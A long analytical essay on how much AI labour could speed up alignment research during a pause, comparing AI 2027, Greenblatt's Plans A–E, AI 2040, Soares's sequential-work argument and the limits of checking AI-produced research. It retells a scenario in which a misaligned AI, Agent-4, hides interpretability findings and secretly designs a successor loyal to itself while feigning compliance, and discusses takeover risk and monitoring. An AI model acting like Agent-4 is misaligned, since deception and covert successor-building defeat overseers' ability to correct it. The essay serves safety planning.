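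| October 2027 | Agent-4, before its shutdown | 70x |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20x |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200x |

These figures include the time spent waiting for experiments, so they measure the rate of progress and not just the amount of labour. They cover only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into more capable AI. In the story, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so the 10x in June speeds up AI progress as a whole by only about 5x.

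The table's figures are not alignment speedups, because Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capability research. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenBrain has trained it on a lot of capability research and hardly any alignment research, and that alignment research is also inherently harder to train an AI to do. Agent-3 can code an alignment experiment very quickly, but OpenBrain can't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so progress depends on human judgement. About ten people at the company can provide that judgement. According to the same footnotes, the real companies of 2025 each had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI.

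The baseline differs too, because OpenBrain's multiplier is relative only to the company's own pace. If Safer-1's 20x carried over fully to alignment, ten researchers would do the work of 200, which in a field of 1,000 is only a fifth of a baseline-year per year. The outside experts who arrive in October would bring the total to about 50 researchers, who would do one baseline-year per year. Hundreds more have joined by January, and if that makes 300 in all, they would do six. Recruiting would then have raised OpenBrain's pace thirtyfold, more than Safer-1 did. A leader that wants a high alignment speedup should probably plan to bring much of the field inside before the pause begins.

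The story also casts doubt on the higher speedups from Finnveden's arithmetic. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million people thinking without a break. Finnveden's coalition has the equivalent of 230,000. With about 65 times as much labour, OpenBrain speeds up algorithmic progress by only 50x, because it doesn't have enough computing power for all the experiments its AIs would run. If alignment research depends as heavily on experiments, 225x is far too high for Finnveden's coalition, and even 50x may be too high. If much of it is reasoning that needs few experiments, computing power would limit the speedup less.

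### What speedup the slowdown ending needs

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the copies of Agent-4 live through about a decade of "history" in two months. They mean that ideas have a long time to spread and change among the copies, and the figure reflects how fast the copies think. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that an AI does ten years of alignment work in two months, a 60x speedup, but the footnote is the closest *AI 2027* comes to that claim.

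Agent-4 does alignment research for its own purpose, which is to build a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and only appears to follow the Spec. Most of this research looks just like the research OpenBrain asked for, so Agent-4 can do it openly. Some of it helps the humans, because the interpretability results Agent-4 hid are among the first things they recover. Agent-4 had therefore finished part of the required work before the pause began, which a leader in the real world couldn't count on.

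For the alignment work that serves humans, the only indication of speed is a remark in *AI 2027* that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do it alone. Suppose that "many years" means five to ten, and that a group of this size is about as productive as the whole field. OpenBrain reaches Safer-2 roughly three months after the vote, so the implied alignment speedup is

5 / 0.25 = 20x to 10 / 0.25 = 40x

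The range is rough because it is unclear which period the remark covers. It may cover the later systems as well as Safer-2, which would spread the same work over six months and halve both figures. Or it may refer mainly to the work in December, when the new recruits were using Safer-1, which would make the speedup 60x to 120x.

With the same work and a different speedup, the story would go very differently.

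| Alignment speedup | Baseline-years done in the two-month lead | Time to do 5 baseline-years | Time to do 10 baseline-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.5 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10x | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 100x | 17 | 18 days | 5 weeks |

At a 100x speedup, OpenBrain has Safer-2 by mid-November at the latest, without needing the other companies' computing power and with weeks of its lead left for checking. At 10x, Safer-2 arrives in April 2028 at the earliest, four months after DeepCent catches up. At 3x, it arrives in the summer of 2029 or later, and nothing OpenBrain does during its two-month lead makes much difference. To finish within that lead, OpenBrain would need a speedup of at least 30x if the work takes five baseline-years, or 60x if it takes ten.

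Using a safer AI also slows research. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70x, while Safer-1, the version people could supervise, managed 20x. If alignment research slowed in the same proportion, a leader hoping for a 100x speedup from its best AI would get about 29x from one it could safely use, just short of the 30x OpenBrain would need to finish the easier version of the job in time.

The slowdown ending is weak evidence that a short lead is enough, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write a story that ends well. They finished the racing ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from much the same premises, which they found harder. They call its technical alignment assumptions optimistic and say they don't endorse many of the choices in it. The ending is more useful as a list of what has to go right, including a misaligned AI that gets caught, reasoning that people can read,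 and a government willing to give one company half the world's computing power.

The lead may be shorter than two months. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for first place, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) retells the story with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. One month yields a quarter of a baseline-year of alignment work at a 3x speedup, less than one baseline-year at 10x and about eight at 100x. Rodriguez and Cox report that the same team's *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, relies on a deal between the United States and China rather than on a lead.

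## The view that months buy a partial goal and safety takes years

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets from a misaligned AI to an apparently aligned superintelligence in about seven months. Several people who plan for short leads expect much less progress from a few months. They would use the time to produce an AI that people can reasonably trust to continue the work, and they think making superintelligence safe with any confidence would take years.

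*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders its plans by how much political will there is to reduce the danger, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and AI advances slowly over about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company hardly slows down, and a team of perhaps ten people does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to reduce the danger, so the most useful thing to do is build political will.

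Baseline-years of alignment research done under each plan, if the speedup stays constant:

| Plan | Time for safety work | 3x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 9 | 10 to 30 | 100 to 300 |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.7 to 7.5 | 17 to 75 |
| D and E | almost none | almost none | almost none | almost none |

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, with its timeline of 1 to 12 months, is a more detailed version of Plan C that Greenblatt helped write. A constant speedup is least realistic for Plan A, because AI that advances slowly over ten years would spend much of that time at the low end of the speedup range.

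Plan A and Plan C have different goals, so the amount of research each yields isn't the only thing to compare. Nine months at 100x yields more research than ten years at 3x, so anyone who expected 100x and cared only about the amount of research would have little reason to prefer Plan A at 3x to Plan C.

### What Plan C tries to achieve

Greenblatt's Plan C aims for a rapid handoff, which he accepts may be "janky". The company tries to make one generation of AI trustworthy enough to take over AI research and safety work, which it is roughly capable of doing, rather than trying to solve alignment for superintelligence.

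The company is aiming for what Greenblatt calls a "basin of good deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more aligned, wise and competent than itself. The first AI can have flaws, as long as each generation corrects more of them than it adds. If the first AI falls just outside the basin, its flaws may grow, and by then people are no longer checking most of the work.

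Aiming only for a reasonable handoff reduces the work that has to fit into the lead. Suppose a full solution for superintelligence takes 100 baseline-years, of which a reasonable handoff takes five. A company with a six-month lead that keeps one month in reserve has five months to do those five baseline-years of work, which requires a 12x speedup. To do all 100, it would need a 200x speedup even using the full six months.

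The other 95 baseline-years of work would still remain. To finish it in the remaining month, the AIs would have to work at 1,140x the baseline speed. They may not need to finish that quickly, because they can align one successor at a time and use each to help with the next. They might also get rivals to stop, for instance by negotiating a deal or by sharing an alignment method that takes few enough resources that the rivals would choose to use it. Plan C therefore depends on the AIs either working much faster than people could supervise or gaining more time.

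The roadmap describes Plan C as a way to make good use of limited resources, but says the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

### What the extra time seems to be worth

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore cut the risk by about 38 percentage points. In 2026 he raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%, using slightly different definitions, which reduces the gain to about 26 points. He says the risk under Plan A depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan.

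We can use this to estimate roughly how much risk extra time removes. If "almost none" in Plan D means one month, then ten years is 120 times as long, or nearly seven doublings. Each doubling would remove about 5.5 points of risk on the old figures and 3.8 on the new ones. If doubling the speedup reduced risk as much as doubling the time, raising it from 3x to 10x would remove between 7 and 10 points, and raising it from 3x to 100x would remove between 19 and 28.

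These are probably overestimates, because Plan D and Plan A differ in much more than time. Under Plan A, the whole company takes safety seriously, has far more people and computing power to work on it, and is better protected against theft. Its rivals have also agreed to slow down, so no reckless competitor is waiting to overtake it when the pause ends.

Plans D and E both allow little time, but Greenblatt's risk estimate falls from 75% under Plan E to 45% under Plan D, where a small team inside the company tries to reduce the risk. That drop is larger than the entire drop from Plan D to Plan A in his newer figures. So a large part of the benefit in his estimates may come from effort and competence rather than from extra years.

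Comparing the two risks may also be biased in the other direction, understating what the extra time achieves. Governments are more likely to agree to Plan A if they have seen alarming evidence, and they are more likely to see it in worlds where alignment is hard. If so, Plan A would be used on harder problems on average.

A better estimate would compare how the same developer, with the same staff and security, would do with six months and with five years. Supporters of Plan A have been trying to survey researchers about how the chance of success rises with the time available. Until there are good answers, Greenblatt's figures are best read as his judgement of whole scenarios that differ in more than time.

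A longer lead also allows projects that can't be finished in months. One alternative to a handoff is to run copies of human minds on computers, so that people could work at AI speed and wouldn't have to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap gives a rough estimate, with very low confidence, that an enormous effort with powerful AIs could achieve this in three to five years. It describes the idea as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. Nine months at a high speedup could produce many alignment papers, but probably not a working copy of a human mind.

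### If a company will wait only three months

A company may also be unwilling to use up its lead by delaying. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, has asked what to do if a company will accept a delay of at most three months.

In that case, the time available is the shorter of the company's lead and the delay it will accept. Suppose the company is nine months ahead but will delay for only three, and its goal takes ten baseline-years. It would need a speedup of about 13x if it used the whole lead, but it needs 40x with three months. Persuading it to use the rest of its lead would help as much as tripling the speedup, and may well be easier.

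If nobody can persuade it, the remaining option is to reduce the work left for the pause. For a goal of four baseline-years, three months at 3x covers only 0.75 baseline-years, so the field would have to complete the other 3.25 beforehand, which would take 13 months at the same speedup. At 100x, the whole goal takes about two weeks, so preparation hardly matters, at least for getting enough research done. A safety team that doesn't know which speedup it will get should probably prepare for a low one, since it will lose little by having prepared if the speedup turns out to be high.

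The plan that many people in AI safety had in 2024 required only a modest speedup. *Have we already lost?* (2026) reconstructs the plan as buying time, developing AI that could do useful research, and turning that research into technical and policy solutions. The alignment methods of the time only had to work on models that could, for example, make researchers two to three times as productive, not on superintelligence.

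That figure is an example of how capable the first useful models would be, not a forecast of the total speedup, which could grow as those models help align better ones. If the speedup stayed at 2x to 3x, a nine-month pause would yield only 1.5 to 2.3 baseline-years of progress, and ten baseline-years would take 3.3 to 5 years. With a speedup that small, the plan would work only if alignment were fairly easy or the pause were long.

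The planners hoped to get most of their time from voluntary commitments by companies to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Getting many months ahead and then using up that lead was a distant second choice. They put the least effort into turning AI labour into solutions, and many hoped to improvise when the time came.

According to *Have we already lost?*, many of the policy plans then failed and AI advanced faster than expected. Improvised alignment methods worked somewhat better than expected, and Anthropic now seems more likely to get and keep a lead. Both changes make Plan C more plausible, though most of its supporters would have preferred something else. A commenter objected that this had been the plan of one part of the field, and that others had been working on alternatives all along.

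### Asking for a year or two

Carlsmith argues that a developer has to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before building the next. If he is right, one short pause may not be enough. Suppose five generations lie between the leader's current system and superintelligence, and each requires two baseline-years of safety work.

| Time available | Generations made safe at 3x | At 10x | At 100x |
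|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 2 | all 5 |
| 1 year | 1 | all 5 | all 5 |
| 2 years | 3 | all 5 | all 5 |

With these numbers, an extra year makes the most difference at 10x, because it lets the leader finish a job that would be only half done after six months. At 3x the leader is still short after two years. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the generations or the amounts are anything like these, and later generations may well need more work than earlier ones.

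In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an extra year or two as part of a call for the industry to pace its progress. That is roughly the range of Greenblatt's Plan B, and longer than the lead one company can usually expect. The extra time would yield 3 to 6 baseline-years of alignment research at a 3x speedup, 10 to 20 at 10x and 100 to 200 at 100x.

People who want that much time usually look to governments.

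### AI 2040

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year story, but it describes what its authors think should happen rather than what they expect. They call the plan Plan A, as does Greenblatt, who contributed to it. They think superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan.

Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He co-authored *AI 2027* and did some of the writing for the new scenario, but speaks only for himself. In the story, the United States decides it can't slow down alone because China would continue, so it proposes that both countries regulate AI together. China shares some of the same fears, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it.

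Neither country trusts the other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they let AI advance again under a capability limit, which they raise for both countries at the same time.

Under the plan, AI development stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Because these AIs may still be misaligned, the plan relies on keeping them in secure, closely monitored data centres. Their first research task is to make themselves trustworthy enough that people can believe their alignment work. Billions of copies then work on alignment, and Alexander speaks of investing "tens of billions of researcher-years" in it. In the best case, the copies replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment people can prove.

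Alexander describes this stage as lasting about ten years, but if AI stops advancing in the mid-2030s and superintelligence arrives in 2040, the stage would last about five.

### Why so many researchers would still need years

If "tens of billions of researcher-years" means 20 billion over five years, that is four billion researchers working at a time. Compared with an alignment field of 1,000 people, the labour multiplier is four million.

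| How progress depends on labour | Alignment speedup | Baseline-years done in 5 years | Time to do 50 baseline-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 4,000,000x | 20,000,000 | about 7 minutes |
| Square root | 2,000x | 10,000 | 9 days |
| Fourth root | 45x | 220 | 13 months |

If progress grew at least as fast as the square root of labour, a few weeks would be enough for almost any amount of work that people seriously propose. People who hold this view must therefore expect something other than the number of researchers to limit progress, or have a much more demanding goal than Plan C, or both.

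Part of the answer is human supervision, the limit that worried Finnveden. This limit applies until people have good reason to trust the AIs. The hardest work may have to be done before the numbers in the table apply.

Plan A's goal is also more ambitious. Under Plan C, a company proceeds once a handoff looks less dangerous than waiting for its rivals. In *Introducing Plan A*, people give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons only once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. Alexander considers superintelligence an even higher bar. It arrives soon after this handover in the story partly for the sake of the plot, and he would accept a wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed it.

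Some of the remaining work is philosophical. People have to decide what values the AIs should have, how far they should obey governments, and whether they should look for moral truths of their own. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader asked how the AIs in the story had become good at philosophy. One of the authors agreed that this may be very hard and may not happen by default. He hoped that many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and would make progress with them. Adding another billion AIs seems unlikely to replace those years, since the people have to learn too.

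The plan calls for more time for reasons besides alignment. Larsen, who worked on it, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A slower pace would give governments time to work out policy, and make it easier to deal with mass job losses and stop a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. Some of these problems would remain even if AI solved alignment in a week.

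Delay also does less harm than one might expect, if Alexander is right about the economy. He expects AIs at the level of top human experts to cure diseases and produce growth of tens or even hundreds of per cent a year during the pause. Someone who expected these AIs to be much less useful would have a stronger reason to end the pause early.

### Can an agreement last that long?

Alexander himself raises the objection that a deal between rivals may not survive for ten years. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before they collapsed, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He thinks a deal to halt AI progress for fifty years would probably fail, and the race would then restart from the same place.

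He gives other reasons not to take too long. The two countries would find about 98.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to build a decisive lead. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Meanwhile, the world would still face pandemics and the danger of nuclear war without help from more advanced AI. He concludes that the countries should finish within a decade or two.

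This is also the authors' main reply to the objection. They agree that the deal may break down, so they want to use the time to develop AI that can help with alignment. If the deal then fails, much of the research will already exist.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports the authors' own estimate that the deal has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 6.3% a year. The table below combines this risk with a cautious 3x speedup and the wide difficulty range used earlier, in which alignment takes 1 to 1,000 baseline-years. It assumes that research stops helping as soon as the deal fails.

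| Planned length of the deal | Chance it lasts | Chance of solving alignment if it is certain to last | Chance allowing for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 72% | 39% | 35% |
| 10 years | 52% | 49% | 41% |
| 25 years | 19% | 63% | 46% |

At the same 3x speedup, a six-month lead has a 6% chance of success. A ten-year deal with an almost even chance of failing is still far better than a company's lead, because the researchers may solve the problem before the deal fails. The risk of collapse matters more for the longest plans. Extending a reliable deal from 10 years to 25 would add 13 or 14 percentage points to the chance of success, but extending this one adds only about five.

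These figures are too favorable to *AI 2040* in one respect, because they count every year of the deal as equally productive. In the scenario, the most useful AIs arrive in the mid-2030s. A deal that starts in 2029 has about a one in three chance of failing by 2035, before the huge workforce has done much. The later years of the deal may be worth more than all the earlier ones, as can happen when the speedup grows over the course of a lead.

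Friedman's complaint is mainly political. He argues that the authors can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. He reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, which he considers honest but damaging. The authors would answer that a recommendation can be worth making even if people probably won't follow it. But someone still has to plan for the 85 to 97% chance that Plan A doesn't happen, and Greenblatt's own advice in 2025 was to concentrate on Plans C and D.

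Cheating on the deal is a further worry. *AI 2040* estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and argues that it therefore wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might gain even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but China would have to slow its own open projects too, and would risk losing the deal if anyone found the hidden one.

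A critic discussing the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that governments could slow progress in algorithms. He imagined a small American agency trying to determine whether an Indian company had published enough about a new training method, while also handling complaints about biased AIs and a data centre that harms fish. In his scenario, everyone would have copied the method by the time anyone understood it. He guessed that such regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most.

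He would rather destroy much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. Rebuilding it and training leading AIs again might take 10 to 20 years, so there would be time to negotiate another agreement if the first broke down. One of the authors thought this might be at least as good as their own plan. But he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give a country little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, could give it a large one in a world with hardly any. Another reply was that people gain much less from the time if AI doesn't advance much during the deal and they don't use it heavily.

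### Plans that take decades

Some people want an even longer delay. The AI Futures Project's alternatives include Plan S, a shutdown of more than 25 years, which it says might even be better than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", until people can build it safely. The paper says governments are unlikely to adopt the treaty soon, so it describes stages that would lead up to it.

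Supporters of a shutdown tend to think that an AI able to do the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to use. If so, only the speedup from weaker AIs matters, and it might be small. Thirty baseline-years of work takes 30 years with no help from AI (1x) and ten years at 3x. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project about how much work there is could therefore want a pause three times as long just because they don't trust the AIs to help.

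One critic of *AI 2040* wrote that we may be further from knowing how to align AI than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The critic would use a long pause to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic technology, and leave the decision about superintelligence to them. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that making the whole population much more intelligent within 30 years is almost impossible. At the rate of collapse *AI 2040* estimates for its own deal, an agreement would have about a one in seven chance of lasting 30 years.

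## The view that some alignment work cannot be sped up

People who want decades of delay often believe that some alignment research takes a long time no matter how many researchers work on it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on alignment theory, holds this view. He separates research that many people can do at once from research that must be done in sequence because each step requires a proper understanding of the last.

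In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 form four strands that each take 25 years from start to finish. Forty people, with four of them on the long strands, could do everything in 25 years, and forty thousand people would be no faster.

Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the long strands, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

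He thinks many people can share the work of observing how current AIs behave, but that theoretical work is mostly sequential because someone has to find the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. As he reads history, technical fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years would probably be too short, even if the world's best minds joined in.

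His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, such as general relativity. One reader objected that theory is almost uniquely sequential, while engineering can speed up a great deal, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. How much alignment can be sped up depends on how much of the remaining work is theory, so historical examples can't settle the question.

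Soares gives a second illustration in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023). Suppose a researcher has a promising approach that will take 30 years. A second researcher tends to bring a different approach that also takes 30 years, so the field has two 30-year projects instead of one 15-year project.

Adding people shortens the wait only if one of the new approaches is quicker. If each takes between 25 and 35 years, with every length equally likely, the fastest of ten would take about 26 years on average, and the fastest of a hundred about 25. Extra approaches also make success more likely. Ten independent approaches that each have a 10% chance of working give a 65% chance that at least one does, but success would still take at least 25 years.

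### What a fixed share does to the speedup

AI help runs into the same limit if it adds researchers without shortening the sequential part. Take a job that would occupy the field for one year without AI, and let *f* be the fixed share. That part still takes *f* years with AI help. The rest takes (1 − *f*)/*m* years, where *m* is how many times faster AI makes it. Therefore

overall speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*)

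Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies it to alignment. The table gives the overall speedup and, in brackets, the baseline-years of work done in a six-month lead.

| Fixed share | Rest at 3x | Rest at 10x | Rest at 100x | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3x (1.5) | 10x (5) | 100x (50) | no limit |
| 1% | 2.9x (1.5) | 9.2x (4.6) | 50x (25) | 100x (50) |
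| 10% | 2.5x (1.3) | 5.3x (2.6) | 9.2x (4.6) | 10x (5) |
| 50% | 1.5x (0.8) | 1.8x (0.9) | 2x (1) | 2x (1) |

If 10% of the work cannot be sped up, a 3x multiplier falls only slightly, but a 100x multiplier falls by more than nine tenths. With a six-month lead, the choice between 3x and 100x then matters only for goals that take 1.3 to 4.6 baseline-years, rather than 1.5 to 50. If the goal could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 baseline-years, on the logarithmic spread used earlier, the fixed share lowers the chance of success at 100x from 57% to 22%.

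Very large speedups require AI to do almost all of the work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, spoke of automated researchers that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even 1,000 years a week is a speedup of 52,000x. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work, leaving people about ten minutes of each year's worth of work.

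The length of the part that can't be sped up can matter more than its share of the total work. Suppose the goal takes five years of work at the baseline pace, the lead is six months, and the fixed part can't be done at the same time as the rest.

| Length of the fixed part | Multiplier needed on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 10x |
| 1 month | 12x |
| 3 months | 19x |
| 5 months | 55x |
| 6 months or more | no multiplier is enough |

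Doing the two parts in parallel would at best halve the total time, and the job still couldn't finish before the fixed part. If Soares's 25-year strands of work exist and AI can't shorten them, they would take longer than any company's lead and longer than Greenblatt's ten-year Plan A.

The fixed part is therefore the best work to do before the pause. Suppose the fixed part in the last row of the table takes exactly six months. If researchers finish three months of it in advance, the leader can succeed with a multiplier of 18x on the rest. If they instead do three months of the work that AI could have sped up, the plan still fails at any multiplier.

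### Research that only looks good

Progress may also stall because people can't tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. If so, AI could produce 100 times as many papers without bringing the field much closer to a solution.

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* criticises the plan to have AIs align their more capable successors, which OpenAI called superalignment. It compares alignment to an excavation, where enough labour will shift any amount of sand, but there may be bedrock underneath that only a breakthrough can get through. It suggests that bedrock is more likely, and complains that people still haven't agreed on what the AIs doing the research would do.

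A commenter on the post accepted its conclusion but thought it had underplayed the best argument. The commenter argued that a company can only train its AIs to produce research that people find very hard to distinguish from good research, so skilled researchers have to spend a lot of time training the AIs and checking their output. The commenter found AI help with mathematical proofs annoying because mistakes were so hard to spot that using it often seemed to slow the work down. The commenter guessed that the overall speedup was unlikely to exceed 3x, and that research might even slow down if some mistakes got through.

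The commenter admitted that this figure is an intuition, but we can work out what it would require. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* gives the example of a paper that would take a person 100 hours to write and one hour to check. If an AI writes it instantly, the researcher's speedup is at most 100x. The speedup is smaller if checking takes longer or if many papers are bad.

| Hours to check a paper | Papers that turn out to be good | Hours of checking per good paper | Largest possible speedup |
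|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 | 100x |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10x |
| 10 | all | 10 | 10x |
| 10 | 3 in 10 | 33 | 3x |

Ten hours seems modest for checking a difficult theoretical paper, so a ceiling of 3x is plausible for that kind of work. But several people can share the checking, which they can't do with Soares's long strands. A leader with ten times as many good reviewers could check ten times as many papers, though finding those reviewers would be difficult.

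The scarce skill in alignment research may be choosing the problem. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of this research, and that the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months.

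The table also assumes that reviewers find every mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more mistakes in research done by AIs than in research done by humans. Training on human approval teaches an AI to avoid the mistakes people notice, but not the ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

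Many papers may also share the same error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. The last nine papers then add almost nothing to the first, even though output measured in papers is ten times higher.

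Other sciences usually discover such errors eventually. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment cast doubt on it in 1887, and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity didn't need it. Alignment researchers may not have 18 years to correct a mistake, and they may not survive it if they deploy a misaligned AI in the meantime.

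### AIs that think faster

Soares's 25 years are years of human thought, and a computer can think faster than a person. The simulated researchers in Finnveden's *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* work through a sequence of ideas 15 times as fast as a human, so they would finish a 25-year strand in 20 months and a 30-year approach in two years. This is a good answer to the claim that sequential work can't be sped up, but a short lead still wouldn't be enough. In six months these AIs would get through 7.5 years of sequential thought. They would have to be 50 times as fast as a human to get through 25 years of it in that time.

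AIs that think fast may also have to wait for slow experiments. If ordinary training tends to produce scheming AIs, researchers may need to try several ways of training a model from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power. And if people have to understand each step before the AIs build on it, the research can go only as fast as people can follow it. People could instead let the AIs keep working and step in only when they found a problem, but a mistake found late might invalidate all the work that depended on it.

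It is also unclear whether faster work can replace the new generation of researchers that Soares thinks a field needs. A developer could start fresh copies of an AI that haven't spent years working in the old framework. But those copies would share the same training, which is one reason Bowkis and colleagues expect them to make the same mistakes.

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* reports that Soares, like many shutdown supporters, also worries that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He wants AIs that match the best human researchers, and he thinks the first of these may not be schemers, partly because an AI can contribute to a long project through limited tasks without having long-term goals.

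### Problems with checkable answers

Carlsmith answers the worry about judgement by separating research according to how people evaluate it. Some alignment work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where a wrong interpretation tends to lead to wrong predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging both kinds. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or making an overall case that a system is safe. People can evaluate this research only by thinking and arguing, and their record in comparable fields, such as philosophy and predicting the future, is much weaker.

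In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that reduced ten common alignment failures. This was the most checkable kind of work, because benchmarks scored every method and nobody had to judge by eye whether it worked. The best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

However, when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The experiment succeeded because people had chosen three to five suitable benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour in future, in which people choose the benchmarks, AIs search for methods, and people refine the results. They also distinguish their ten failures from problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't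 say. A high multiplier on the ten failures is therefore weak evidence about how much AIs would speed up work on problems that are hard to supervise.

Carlsmith would use the alignment work that can be checked to make the rest easier to judge. Huge numbers of AI researchers could run experiments on ways of evaluating research, such as breaking a hard question into simpler ones or having AIs debate it in front of a human judge. They could also study models' internal workings to learn when to trust the models.

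How far this would go is uncertain. Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it. Human experts might be in the same position with superhuman research. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the simpler questions will still need expert judgement, and that someone has to combine the answers, which may share the same errors. AI reviewers are also more useful when they find a flaw, because people can usually confirm it but can't easily confirm a report that a paper has none.

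In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader said Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. Carlsmith agreed with another reader that AI capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

Being able to check answers also does little to reduce the need to do some work in sequence. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance that people could test through its predictions. Soares uses general relativity as an example of work that took someone years of concentrated thought. Both are right, because a theory can be easy to test and still take a long time to find.

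### Aligning only the next system

The leader may not need the hardest theory before its rivals catch up. Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be such an AI. He expects it to be much easier, and is cautiously optimistic that it won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

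If he is right, much less sequential work has to fit into the lead. Suppose the next system requires a tenth of the sequential thought in Soares's model, or 2.5 years. At 15 times human speed, AIs could do this in two months, leaving four months of a six-month lead for everything else. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction, but someone could accept most of Soares's argument about superintelligence and still think that a short lead is enough for this smaller goal.

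The plan gains little if the smaller goal is nearly as hard as the larger one. As *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* points out, the developer would then have two hard problems instead of one. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects more broadly that companies choosing this route intend to rely on a technique nobody has ever used, even though they don't expect to solve alignment themselves and don't know how hard it is.

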